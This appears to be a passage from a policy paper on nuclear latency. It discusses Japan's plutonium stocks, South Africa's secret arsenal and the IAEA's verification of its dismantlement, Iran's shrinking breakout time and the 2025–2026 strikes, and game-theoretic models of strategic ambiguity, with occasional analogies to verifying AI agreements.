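All nuclear material in Japan is under IAEA safeguards, and Japan has also accepted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that its work for 2025 had found no sign that Japan had diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities.

Japan's accounts show how closely its plutonium is tracked. At the end of 2025 the reprocessing plants held 3,781 kilograms, and the year's measurements were 3.2 kilograms below the amount expected from the records. The Cabinet Office says such gaps can come from measurement error or from plutonium sticking to equipment. The gap is less than half a significant quantity, in a stock of more than 470 significant quantities. If Rokkasho processes tonnes of plutonium a year, the same proportional error will amount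 to much more material. Japan publishes more than the international guidelines call for, but less than it once did. In *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, published by a Japanese citizens' group, Matsukubo complains that the government no longer breaks the figures down by plant and process and now merges the holdings of two operators.

Inspectors can't rule out a change of policy. The NPT allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Japan is unlikely to withdraw, mostly because of its alliance with the United States. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Prime Minister Eisaku Satō told the American ambassador that it was only common sense for Japan to have nuclear weapons too. In January 1965 President Lyndon Johnson assured him of American protection. Building a bomb would put that protection and Japan's supply of nuclear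 fuel at risk. Whitlark and Mehta add that Japan received substantial American military and economic aid after 1972, which they credit to Japan keeping its nuclear programme civilian and open.

### Hedge or by-product

Japanese officials considered building nuclear weapons in the late 1960s. The cabinet's intelligence office asked a small group of scholars whether Japan could build them and whether it should. In reports of 1968 and 1970, the scholars concluded that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs but advised against it, because a serious force would be very expensive, Japan's crowded cities would still be vulnerable, and the country would end up isolated. But a 1969 paper by a Foreign Ministry planning committee proposed that Japan go without nuclear weapons for the time being, keep the economic and technical potential to make them, and prevent other countries from interfering with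 that potential. Japanese newspapers revealed the scholars' reports and the ministry's paper in 1994.

The 1969 paper describes hedging almost exactly, and later politicians have sometimes talked in the same way. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, said he saw no need for Japan to have nuclear weapons. But he wanted to keep its nuclear power stations because they would allow it to make a warhead fairly quickly, which he called a tacit deterrent. Japan also took until 1976 to ratify the NPT, which it had signed in 1970. Statistical evidence also suggests hedging. Across all latent states, Whitlark and Mehta found that alliances, rivalries and economic capacity explained who became latent, while energy needs generally did not. They still describe Japan's present aims as purely civilian, and a pattern across 32 countries can't establish Japan's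 motives.

Japan's plutonium stock grew because breeder reactors failed and other reactors closed, which suggests it was a by-product of the energy programme rather than a weapons reserve. The energy argument for reprocessing was real, if optimistic. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission estimates that reprocessing 1,000 kilograms of spent fuel yields about 100 kilograms of MOX and 130 kilograms of recycled uranium fuel. A government that wanted plutonium for bombs would probably not have left most of it in Europe, or agreed, as Japan did in 2014, to give the United States more than 300 kilograms of research plutonium, some of it weapons-grade.

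The strongest remaining reason for suspicion is that Japan kept paying for Rokkasho when it already had more plutonium than it could burn. But local politics could also explain this. Aomori, the prefecture where the plant stands, accepted spent fuel from all over the country on the understanding that Japan would reprocess it there. Under a 1998 agreement, the fuel would have to leave if the project failed, and the power stations have limited room to take it back.

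The evidence suggests that Japan's weapons option was a by-product of its civilian nuclear programme, and that some officials were glad to have it. To show that Japan hedged deliberately, we would need evidence that a cabinet kept a plant because of the weapons option, and the 1969 paper is only a committee's proposal. Narang's category of insurance hedging, in which a state prepares in case its ally's security guarantee fails, fits Japan's situation better than it fits any decision Japan is known to have made. The distinction may not matter much to China or North Korea, because the plants and the plutonium would be the same either way.

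### The debate over the non-nuclear principles

Satō's government announced in 1967 that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them, or allow them into the country. Parliament endorsed these Three Non-Nuclear Principles in 1971. They are a policy, not a statute, and Japan did not always keep to the third. Lu (2026) recalls in *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* that a Foreign Ministry panel found Tokyo had secretly agreed during the Cold War to let American ships carrying nuclear weapons call at Japanese ports under certain conditions.

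Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, had long wanted to revise the third principle, the ban on introducing nuclear weapons into Japan. In November 2025 atomic-bomb survivors and other groups protested outside parliament against her position. In June 2026 her coalition partner called for a "realistic review" of the ban, and from July the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said repeatedly that Japan should discuss nuclear policy without taboo. Takaichi told parliament on 14 October that her government still upheld the principles but that there was room to discuss their wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report that draws on the newspaper *Nikkei*.

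By November the government had a more definite plan. *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), a report from the Jiji news agency, described an exception to the non-nuclear principles that would let American nuclear weapons enter Japan in an emergency. Ministers were considering it for the three security documents they mean to revise by the end of the year, and the principles themselves would stay. The idea goes back to 2010, when the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, told parliament that a government might one day have to allow a port call with such weapons aboard and answer to the public for it. Two weeks after the Jiji report, Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) reported, citing the *Asahi* newspaper, that the government might also delete the principles from the preamble to its arms export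 rules.

The exception concerns American weapons and would leave Japan's ban on production, its NPT membership and IAEA inspection as they are. It might even make a Japanese bomb less likely, if it gives Tokyo more confidence in the American guarantee. Lu, writing for Xinhua, overlooks much of this in calling the change the easiest first step towards a nuclear Japan, but also reports that people close to Takaichi have openly suggested that Japan should have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's argument about restraint depends on what rivals believe, so Japan can lose some of its reputation for restraint even if it separates no more plutonium.

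### South Africa's enrichment plant and its bombs

South Africa's programme grew out of gold mining. The country's gold ore contains uranium, and by 1955 sixteen mines were operating in the uranium industry, according to the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI, 2008). Enriched uranium sells for more than raw uranium, and in 1970 the government set up a corporation to enrich uranium. Its engineers developed their own process, which used no centrifuges and consumed a lot of electricity. According to the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy*, the United States supplied the country's first research reactor, SAFARI-1, and for years also supplied its highly enriched fuel and trained its technicians.

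Barletta and Ellington (1999), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, trace the country's official interest in nuclear explosives to a 1969 committee that looked into using them to break up rock for mining. Secret research followed in 1971. In 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster turned this research into a programme for a limited nuclear deterrent, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the main public record of what inspectors learned.

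By mid-1977 the scientists had built a device that lacked only its uranium core, and workers had dug two test shafts at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert. South Africa planned to rehearse an underground test there with uranium that could not explode. The Soviet Union and the United States both noticed the preparations, and South Africa abandoned the site. The preparations made the country seem closer to a working bomb than it was. Its pilot enrichment plant delivered its first highly enriched uranium in 1978 and had enough for one device only in the second half of 1979, about two years after the site was discovered.

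The government was embarrassed and transferred the weapons work from the scientists to Armscor, the state arms company. Armscor moved it to a building called Circle, hidden inside a vehicle testing centre. The first device with a uranium core, finished in November 1979, was suitable only for an underground demonstration. A second followed in 1982 and four more between 1987 and 1989. When the government stopped production in November 1989, it also had the core and some other parts of a seventh. All were gun-type weapons, which fire one piece of uranium into another, a design simple enough that it didn't need a test. South Africa expected each to explode with the force of 14,000 to 19,000 tonnes of TNT.

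The gap between 1982 and 1987 has two explanations. The IAEA attributed it mainly to a strict engineering programme for safety and security. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) reports that a dummy test in about 1982 exposed a serious safety defect, and that the programme delivered no usable weapon until 1988. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, was the only member of the IAEA team with clearance to study the designs. The two accounts are compatible, since a serious defect would require strict safety work, but by Kelley's account South Africa had little in hand while the war in neighbouring Angola was going badly.

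South Africa was therefore latent only for a short time. It had a nuclear explosive from November 1979, and other governments had reason to think so but no proof. They knew in outline that Japan could make a bomb and had reason to think it had not. South Africa's experience is better evidence about concealment and doubt than about whether an unbuilt weapon can deter.

### Whether the three-phase strategy worked

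Kelley sets out the strategy as South African officials described it afterwards. In the first phase, the government would keep others unsure whether it had nuclear weapons and rely on the doubt to deter them. If that was not enough, it would privately tell Western powers, above all the United States, that it had the weapons, to gain leverage over them. In the last phase, it would explode a device underground. Officials long kept this option open, and in 1988 Armscor had a shaft at Vastrap renovated even though foreign satellites were watching the site.

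South Africa never went beyond the first phase. Doubt about its weapons did not stop Cuban forces with Soviet support from fighting in Angola, where the war escalated until a ceasefire in 1989. By 1988 South African aircraft could hardly operate outside the country's borders. Nor did the doubt lead the West to lift its sanctions. It may have added to South Africa's isolation. In a 1986 resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Implementation of the Declaration on the Denuclearization of Africa* (1987), the General Assembly condemned the country's "frenzied acquisition of nuclear-weapon capability" and called it an instrument of blackmail.

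The arsenal was meant to protect South Africa itself. Nobody invaded, but there is little sign that anyone planned to, so the lack of an invasion doesn't show whether the arsenal worked. South Africa never tried the private disclosure on which its strategy most depended. Kelley doubts that the weapons had any military purpose. The armed forces had set no requirement for the size of the explosion, and a handful of bombs would have done little against troops spread over open country. South Africa would have had no bombs left after using them, and the Soviet Union backed its opponents.

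The first phase did not require finished weapons, unlike the second and third, which South Africa never reached. Between 1982 and 1987 the country had one demonstration device and one defective prototype, and outsiders were about as uncertain as they would have been if it had six working bombs or none.

### Dismantling the arsenal in secret

F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and quickly decided to give up the weapons. The war in Angola had ended, and apartheid was nearly over. *I At Least Want to Be Guilty*, a scholarly chapter that stresses foreign pressure channelled through the IAEA, still accepts the end of apartheid as the immediate cause. Cost also played a part, since the previous government had already decided in 1985 to limit the arsenal to seven devices.

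On 26 February 1990, De Klerk gave written orders to destroy the weapons. Technicians melted down the uranium cores and returned the metal to the Atomic Energy Corporation between March and September 1991. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July, during this work, and signed its safeguards agreement on 16 September, ten days after the last delivery. The treaty did not require the country to disclose what the uranium had been for. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the corporation, later explained that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

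Kelley writes that after South Africa joined the NPT, its nuclear weapons stayed in storage at Circle, intact except for their uranium, "as a hedge to allow a return to an active programme". Inspectors had the uranium under safeguards by then, so they would probably have noticed such a return, but for some twenty months no one told them about the stored weapons. On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documents. Officials finished within six days, and on 24 March he publicly disclosed the programme to parliament.

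### Testing whether the declaration was complete

Inspectors can show that a declaration is correct by visiting the listed sites and measuring what is there. Showing that it is complete is harder, because they have to rule out anything the state has left off the list. The same problem applies to any agreement on AI models. The IAEA began checking the completeness of South Africa's declaration in late 1991, more than a year before de Klerk's announcement.

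The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the team checked for hidden material. If nothing has been hidden, the uranium-235 that entered a plant should equal the total in its product, waste and known losses. South Africa offered the operating records of the pilot plant that had made the bomb material. The team thought this insufficient and obtained accounting records, electricity consumption since 1980, and the history of all uranium flows, including imports. The safeguards agreement required a state to keep records for only five years, but many of these had survived from the mid-1970s.

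The uranium accounts did not balance. The most likely cause was the waste, known as depleted uranium, which the plant's managers had considered nearly worthless and had not measured carefully. In an invented example, a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing about 710 kilograms of uranium-235, and discards 99 tonnes as waste. If the books record the waste as 0.50% uranium-235 and the true figure is 0.47%, they overstate its uranium-235 content by about 30 kilograms. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so an error of 0.03 percentage points in measuring the waste can hide enough material for a bomb.

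The team reported the discrepancy in September 1992 and concluded that it had found no evidence that South Africa's inventory was incomplete. As far as anyone has since discovered, the uranium inventory was complete. Yet the inspectors had already visited Vastrap, where they saw a metal shed and were told that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. They had also visited Building 5000 at Pelindaba, the main nuclear research site, where the weapons scientists had carried out experiments. They reported no evidence of nuclear testing at Vastrap and did not mention the shafts. Safeguards agreements cover a state's nuclear material and facilities, so South Africa's declaration could satisfy them while leaving out the six weapons that the material had come from. The best clue was the large quantity of weapons-grade uranium metal in the declared stock, for which a country without a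 weapons programme would have had little use.

After de Klerk's speech, the team returned for three long visits in 1993 with a wider task. It used thousands of operating records to re-examine periods when the enrichment plant had been running or shut down, and learned of chemical losses peculiar to the plant's gas mixture. The discrepancy shrank until it fell within normal uncertainty. The inspectors also estimated from the plant's operating history how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, and the result agreed with the declared amount. The two checks are not fully independent, because both rest on records that South Africa had kept, but forging fifteen years of consistent power, production and transfer data would have been a large undertaking.

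Sources disagree about why the uranium figures were reconciled. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by the former IAEA safeguards chief Olli Heinonen, credits the inclusion of previously unreported uranium from the weapons. The IAEA's 1993 report is the better guide. It found that the weapons uranium was already back with the Atomic Energy Corporation and under safeguards when the agreement took effect, and it attributes the improvement to the old records.

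Inspectors checked the weapons separately, comparing log books showing how each weapon had been built with handwritten lists from the dismantling, and matching the identification numbers on surviving parts. They had to take some things on trust because South Africa had kept no records of how it took apart the demonstration device or how much natural and depleted uranium it had used in experiments. At Vastrap, the IAEA counted a shaft as useless once repairing it would be harder or more expensive than digging a new one. In July 1993, inspectors watched workers fill the shafts with sand and concrete.

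South Africa let the inspectors go wherever they asked, including sites with no known part in the programme. It refused in advance to discuss two subjects, its foreign suppliers and the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the weapons. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, considers these limits reasonable and says they did not stop the inspectors from settling the matter. This is fair as to whether any bombs remained, but it leaves open who had helped to build them. Kelley suspects that magnets made at Circle may have reached the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which sold enrichment technology to Iran and Libya.

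Within six months, IAEA inspectors had a clear picture of South Africa's weapons and a reasonably complete one of its uranium. By Kelley's account, the weapons side took about 30 person-days in the field, while reconciling the uranium took hundreds. The IAEA finished verifying the correctness of the first declaration by 1995, made a last special round of visits in 2004, and was still characterising some of the uranium waste in 2012. It did not formally conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010, nineteen years after South Africa had joined the treaty. Part of the delay was legal, since this conclusion requires an Additional Protocol and South Africa's came into force in 2002. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from an American government laboratory, counts South Africa, along with Iraq and North Korea,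 among the experiences that led to the Protocol.

The inspectors had unusual advantages, because the government wanted them to succeed, the plant had stopped running, and its old papers still existed. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, IAEA officials who worked on the case, stress that getting into closed plants and old archives took a lot of effort and South African cooperation. South Africa now holds highly enriched uranium for civilian use under ordinary safeguards. The IAEA kept the detailed inspection files to itself and then lost them, and when some turned up in 2008, a clerk destroyed them.

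## Iran: threshold status, preventive attack and the loss of inspections

South Africa opened its plants and archives to the IAEA after its weapons programme had ended. Iran, by contrast, expanded its capacity to enrich uranium after 2018 until it needed only days to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Israel and the United States then bombed its nuclear sites, and the IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium.

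### How the 2015 deal bought a year

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany agreed to ease sanctions in return. The limits were meant to ensure that, for at least ten years, Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Iran could hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for American legislators. Uranium hexafluoride is the gas that centrifuges spin. Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type.

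Iran would have needed about a year under these limits to make enough 90% uranium for one bomb, by a rough calculation. Making that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment. The old machines each did a little less than one unit a year, so together they could supply about 4,500 a year. At that rate the work would take about thirteen months. Starting from the permitted stock would have saved some time. But the stock held only about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms, and Iran would have lost time adapting the plant to enrich to 90%.

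A year's warning helps only if someone notices when the year starts, so the deal let the IAEA monitor more than ordinary safeguards do, including the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Like other breakout estimates, the one-year figure left out secret plants, which American agencies thought Iran was more likely to use than its declared ones. American intelligence expected work on the weapon itself to take a year too, but Iran could have done that work while enriching the uranium, so the total was still about a year.

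### From a year to less than a week

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. From July 2019 the IAEA found Iran exceeding the deal's limits, and in February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring. By March 2022 an American official put the breakout time at as little as one week. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that breakout time was "probably less than one week".

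By June 2025 Iran had more and better centrifuges, almost 22,000 in all, but the bigger change was that it could feed them uranium already enriched to 60%. Enriching 43 kilograms of that uranium to 90%, enough for one bomb, takes fewer than 100 separative work units, compared with about 5,000 when starting from natural uranium. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges could have done that final enrichment in about a week, not counting the time needed to rearrange the plant.

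Returning to the deal would not have restored the full year of breakout time, because Iranian engineers had learned to run more efficient centrifuges. The American research centre CSIS had warned in *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* that the full year might soon be impossible to recover.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) explains that the agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. With a breakout time under a week, Iran could in principle have completed a breakout between two monthly checks, unless inspectors came more often than the goal required. Similarly, how long a state has to respond to a rival's secret advance in AI depends on how fast the rival can move and how soon others notice.

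### What 440.9 kilograms amounts to

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. The stock had tripled in thirteen months, based on the May 2024 figure from the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), an American research group. Fortune (2025) gives the figures for February and May 2025.

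| Date | Uranium enriched up to 60% (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2024 | 142.1 | 3.4 |
| February 2025 | 274.8 | 6.6 |
| 17 May 2025 | 408.6 | 9.8 |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 | 10.6 |

The last column divides Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% by about 42 kilograms, the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The result is a little over ten, which is why Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, spoke of as many as ten bombs. Iran also had about 6,000 kilograms enriched up to 5%, which held up to 300 kilograms of uranium-235. That was more than the 60% stock held, but turning it into bomb material would take far more work. The low-enriched stock probably explains how American intelligence could write in November 2024, when the 60% stock was much smaller, that Iran had enough material for more than a dozen weapons if it enriched it further.

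The figure of ten counts only material, and only roughly. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) points out that a significant quantity allows for losses in manufacturing and is not the minimum for a bomb. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms where the IAEA uses 8. Iran might not need to enrich the uranium further at all. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) estimates that 40 kilograms of the 60% material would be enough for an implosion weapon, in which explosives squeeze the uranium from all sides, while the simpler gun-type design would need 80. The same stock could therefore supply about eleven implosion weapons or five gun-type weapons.

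To build a bomb, Iran would also have to turn the enriched uranium gas into metal, shape the metal, and surround it with explosives that go off together. The Congressional Research Service reads the IAEA's reports as indicating that Iran has neither a viable design nor a suitable detonation system, and that it may lack experience with uranium metal. American officials estimated in 2022 that this work would take about a year, and in 2023 that it would take several months. A bomb that a missile can carry is harder to build. According to the United States, Iran was working on one for its Shahab-3 missile until it halted its weapons programme in 2003. In May 2025, Iran could therefore have produced the material for a bomb within days, but would probably have needed months to build one.

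### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed for years to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stressed that the evidence for this finding concerned past work, and that the IAEA had found no sign of a current illicit programme. Also on 12 June, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it the next day, but Israel attacked Iran that day and the visit never took place.

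Iran had declared the plant late under modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran stopped applying this rule in February 2021, although the IAEA holds that Iran is still bound by it. The older version requires notice only about 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

Israel bombed Natanz and Isfahan and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States struck Fordow, a deeply buried enrichment plant, with its largest conventional bomb, and fired cruise missiles at Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting stopped on 24 June. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reports that neither government presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. American agencies had judged earlier that year that it was not building one, and Iranian and American negotiators were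 about to hold a sixth round of talks when Israel attacked. On the public evidence, the Israeli and American attacks were preventive.

Officials immediately disagreed about the damage. A leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment estimated that the attacks had set Iran's nuclear program back "maybe a few months", the Pentagon said one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said many years. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching again within months. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled every installed centrifuge. For the first time in over fifteen years, it published no breakout estimate, because it did not know how many spare centrifuges had survived or whether Iran could reach its uranium. American and Iranian officials have both said in 2026 that Iran has not resumed enrichment.

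In February 2026 the United States and Iran were talking again. They met in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with Grossi attending, and technical discussions were due in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel launched a large-scale offensive whose stated aim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, was to destroy Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities. The strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but most hit conventional military targets. The IAEA's satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr power station.

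The 2026 war hardly changed the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a weapon. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reported in May that the estimate was still up to a year, the figure analysts had reached in the summer of 2025. American intelligence had expected about the same total time under the 2015 deal. On these estimates, the bombing restored roughly the margin the deal had provided, but without inspectors who could have detected Iran shortening it.

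### What inspectors have lost

Inspectors' access shrank in stages. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety in June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how inspections would restart. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board adopted a resolution demanding an account of the uranium. Inspectors still visited undamaged sites, and by late February 2026 they had been to all of them except an unfinished power station that contains no nuclear material. Since the second attack they have visited only Bushehr, in June and September.

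The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record from seals, cameras and repeated measurements that normally lets inspectors say material is still where they last measured it. The record for centrifuges broke in 2021, and the IAEA does not expect to restore it. For uranium, the agency could start again by measuring what is there, but the result might still be unclear. One bomb's worth is less than a tenth of the uranium enriched to 60%, and if that much were missing, inspectors would have to work out whether the bombing had scattered it or Iran had taken it.

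Araghchi said in March 2026 that the uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. The IAEA knows that Iran stored some of the uranium in tunnels at Isfahan, and in early February the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance in satellite images. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) names Fordow, a tunnel at Natanz and nearby Pickaxe Mountain as other places where the uranium may be buried.

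No inspector has seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels. In a 2025 analysis, the Institute inferred that Iran had built parts of the plant but had probably not installed centrifuges. Iran says the plant was also attacked, but nobody outside Iran can check this. The IAEA therefore cannot verify that Iran's declaration of the plant is correct, let alone complete.

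Iran says normal inspections are impossible while it is under attack. In June 2026 it signed a memorandum with the United States that reaffirmed its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. IAEA chief Grossi said the deal gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in (Reuters, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). By September Iran was calling the demand for routine inspections "irrational", according to the Iranian state media report *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (PressTV, 2026). In November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

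Another of Iran's deputy foreign ministers, Kazem Gharibabadi, raised a different objection on 16 November, suggesting that requests for access might be meant to find out how well American bombs had worked (Stephen, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*). Even if the IAEA's motives are proper, a verified account of where the uranium lies would help anyone planning to bomb or seize it. The IAEA replies that Iran's treaty obligations do not depend on the removal of threats, and it has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account and to return gradually. On 19 November the United States, which had bombed the sites, joined Britain, France and Germany in telling the IAEA's board that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

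### Rival readings of the attacks

Iran's latency may have given Israel a motive for the 2025 attack, but it doesn't explain the timing well. In early 2025 the 60% stock was growing by about three bombs' worth a quarter. When the IAEA reported this at the end of May, the office of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said it showed that Iran was "totally determined to complete its nuclear weapons program", as Berry reported for the German broadcaster DW. But breakout time had been down to about a week since 2022, and Israel waited three years. In the meantime Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes and Trump had returned to office, so a change in military opportunity or American politics may have decided the date. Growing capacity explains the attack of February 2026 even less well, because Iran then had no enrichment plant known to be working. The attackers may have feared the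 missing uranium, or had other aims, such as destroying Iran's missiles.

Others could say that Iran's latency was too weak to deter an attack. Iran was probably months from a bomb and the June war lasted twelve days, which fits the problem of delayed punishment that Fuhrmann describes. Or Iran's latency may have been too visible. Iran had declared Natanz and Fordow, and the IAEA published the size of the stock to a tenth of a kilogram, so the attackers knew where to aim and had good reason to think that no bomb existed yet. But Japan's plutonium is just as visible and nobody has attacked Japan, so visibility seems to be dangerous only for a state that its rivals already distrust and that has no powerful ally.

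Iran's record also falls short of the restraint that Fuhrmann's theory requires. Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons enriching uranium to 60%, and it had cut back monitoring. Yet American intelligence agencies thought it had not restarted work on a weapon. The attack supports the theory if analysts code Iran as racing for a weapon, and counts against it if they code Iran as restrained. Knowing that Israel attacked could bias that choice, so the coding should rest on Iran's conduct before June 2025.

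The attacks could have strengthened the case for a weapon, whatever caused them. According to Sukin and Mukherjee's summary in *The Evolving Global Landscape of Nuclear Security*, Nicole Grajewski and Jane Darby Menton argue that the attacks made Tehran feel much more vulnerable and lowered the political barriers to a bomb. The strikes of 2026 also killed Khamenei, who by the American account had suspended the weapons programme in 2003 and never reauthorised it. So far Iran's conduct gives mixed evidence about whether it is moving towards a bomb. In June 2025 its parliament drafted a bill to leave the NPT but passed only the law against cooperating with the IAEA. In November 2026 Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior official, said Iran might enrich to 90% for propulsion systems, though this is not government policy. Stephen found no verified evidence that Iran had used the absence of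 inspectors to move towards a bomb.

Records of the Israeli and American decisions would be the best evidence of why the attacks happened. If ministers argued mainly about the stockpile and the shrinking breakout time, Iran's latency provoked the attacks. If they argued mainly about Iran's weakened defences and Trump's support, latency was at most a long-standing motive. The records might also show whether planners feared that Iran would respond by finishing a bomb. If they weighed that risk and dismissed it, Iran's latency was too weak to protect it in 2025. If they had dropped an earlier plan because of the same fear, latency had deterred them for a time.

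Whether the attacks pushed Iran towards a bomb depends on when any weapons work began. Work on a weapon design, or centrifuges running at Isfahan, before 13 June 2025 would suggest that Iran was already moving towards a bomb and that its attackers had reason to worry. Similar work that began only afterwards would support Grajewski and Menton. Inspectors could find some of this evidence by visiting the Isfahan plant and measuring the uranium. If the uranium enriched to 60% were still in the containers where they last measured it, a rush to build a bomb would look unlikely either before or after the attacks.

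## When uncertainty about a rival's capability prevents war and when it causes it

Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, when inspectors were still measuring its enriched uranium, and again in February 2026, when nobody outside Iran could say where most of it was. Too much else changed between the two attacks for them to show whether uncertainty makes war more or less likely. Game theorists study the question with models, where they can change what a state knows and hold everything else fixed. In some of these models uncertainty protects a weak state and in others it provokes an attack, depending in large part on what the uncertainty is about.

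### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) models a big power that has advanced weapons and a small power that may want them. The small power first decides whether to pay for a weapons programme. The programme may fail, and only the small power learns the result. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who cost little and never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

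The small power does not know whether the big power's leader is a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. A dove would not attack even a defenceless country, a hawk would attack even an armed one, and an opportunist would attack only if he believed the small power was unarmed. There is also a small chance that the small power's leader is what Baliga and Sjöström call "crazy", meaning that he might share his weapons with terrorists. The big power can't rule this out through inspections, which can find weapons but can't determine whether a leader is crazy.

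A state that has weapons might hide them because the big power could take a display of them as a sign of a crazy leader and attack. According to Baliga and Sjöström, a North Korean vice minister gave visiting American scientists a similar reason for ambiguity, saying that the United States might act against the North if they went home and said it already had nuclear weapons. An unarmed state also has an obvious reason to keep inspectors out, so a refusal doesn't prove that a state is armed or that it is unarmed.

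If inspections always reveal what the small power has, opportunists attack whenever it is unarmed, so it always tries to arm. Without inspections, opportunists have to guess whether it is armed, and some hold back. The small power then gets some of the protection of a weapon without building one, which Fuhrmann calls deterrence by doubt. This gives it less reason to start a weapons programme.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack causes the small power a loss of 25, or 5 if it has weapons by then. A weapons programme uses resources worth 7 on the same scale and succeeds half the time. Hidden weapons can't deter an attack, so they help only if one comes, in which case the programme reduces the loss by 10 on average. A normal small power will therefore arm only if it thinks the chance of attack is at least 70%. If the chance were higher, it would certainly arm, and more opportunists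 would hold back. If the chance were lower, it would not arm, and more opportunists would attack. The chance of attack therefore settles at 70%.

The rest of the result depends on the big power's stakes. In one example, the big power loses 10 if it attacks an armed state, 2 if it leaves a normal armed state alone, and 14 if it leaves a crazy one alone. One small power in ten is crazy, and the big power's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 8. Moving from full disclosure to full ambiguity cuts the share of cases in which the small power ends up armed from 50% to 20%, but raises the share in which the big power attacks from 46% to 70%.

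In this example, ambiguity slows the spread of weapons but leads to more wars. All types of big power still prefer it, because they face fewer armed rivals. The small power does slightly worse, since some opportunists who would have left an armed state alone now attack it by mistake. With other numbers, ambiguity could reduce attacks as well as weapons, for instance if most opportunists were only slightly tempted to attack.

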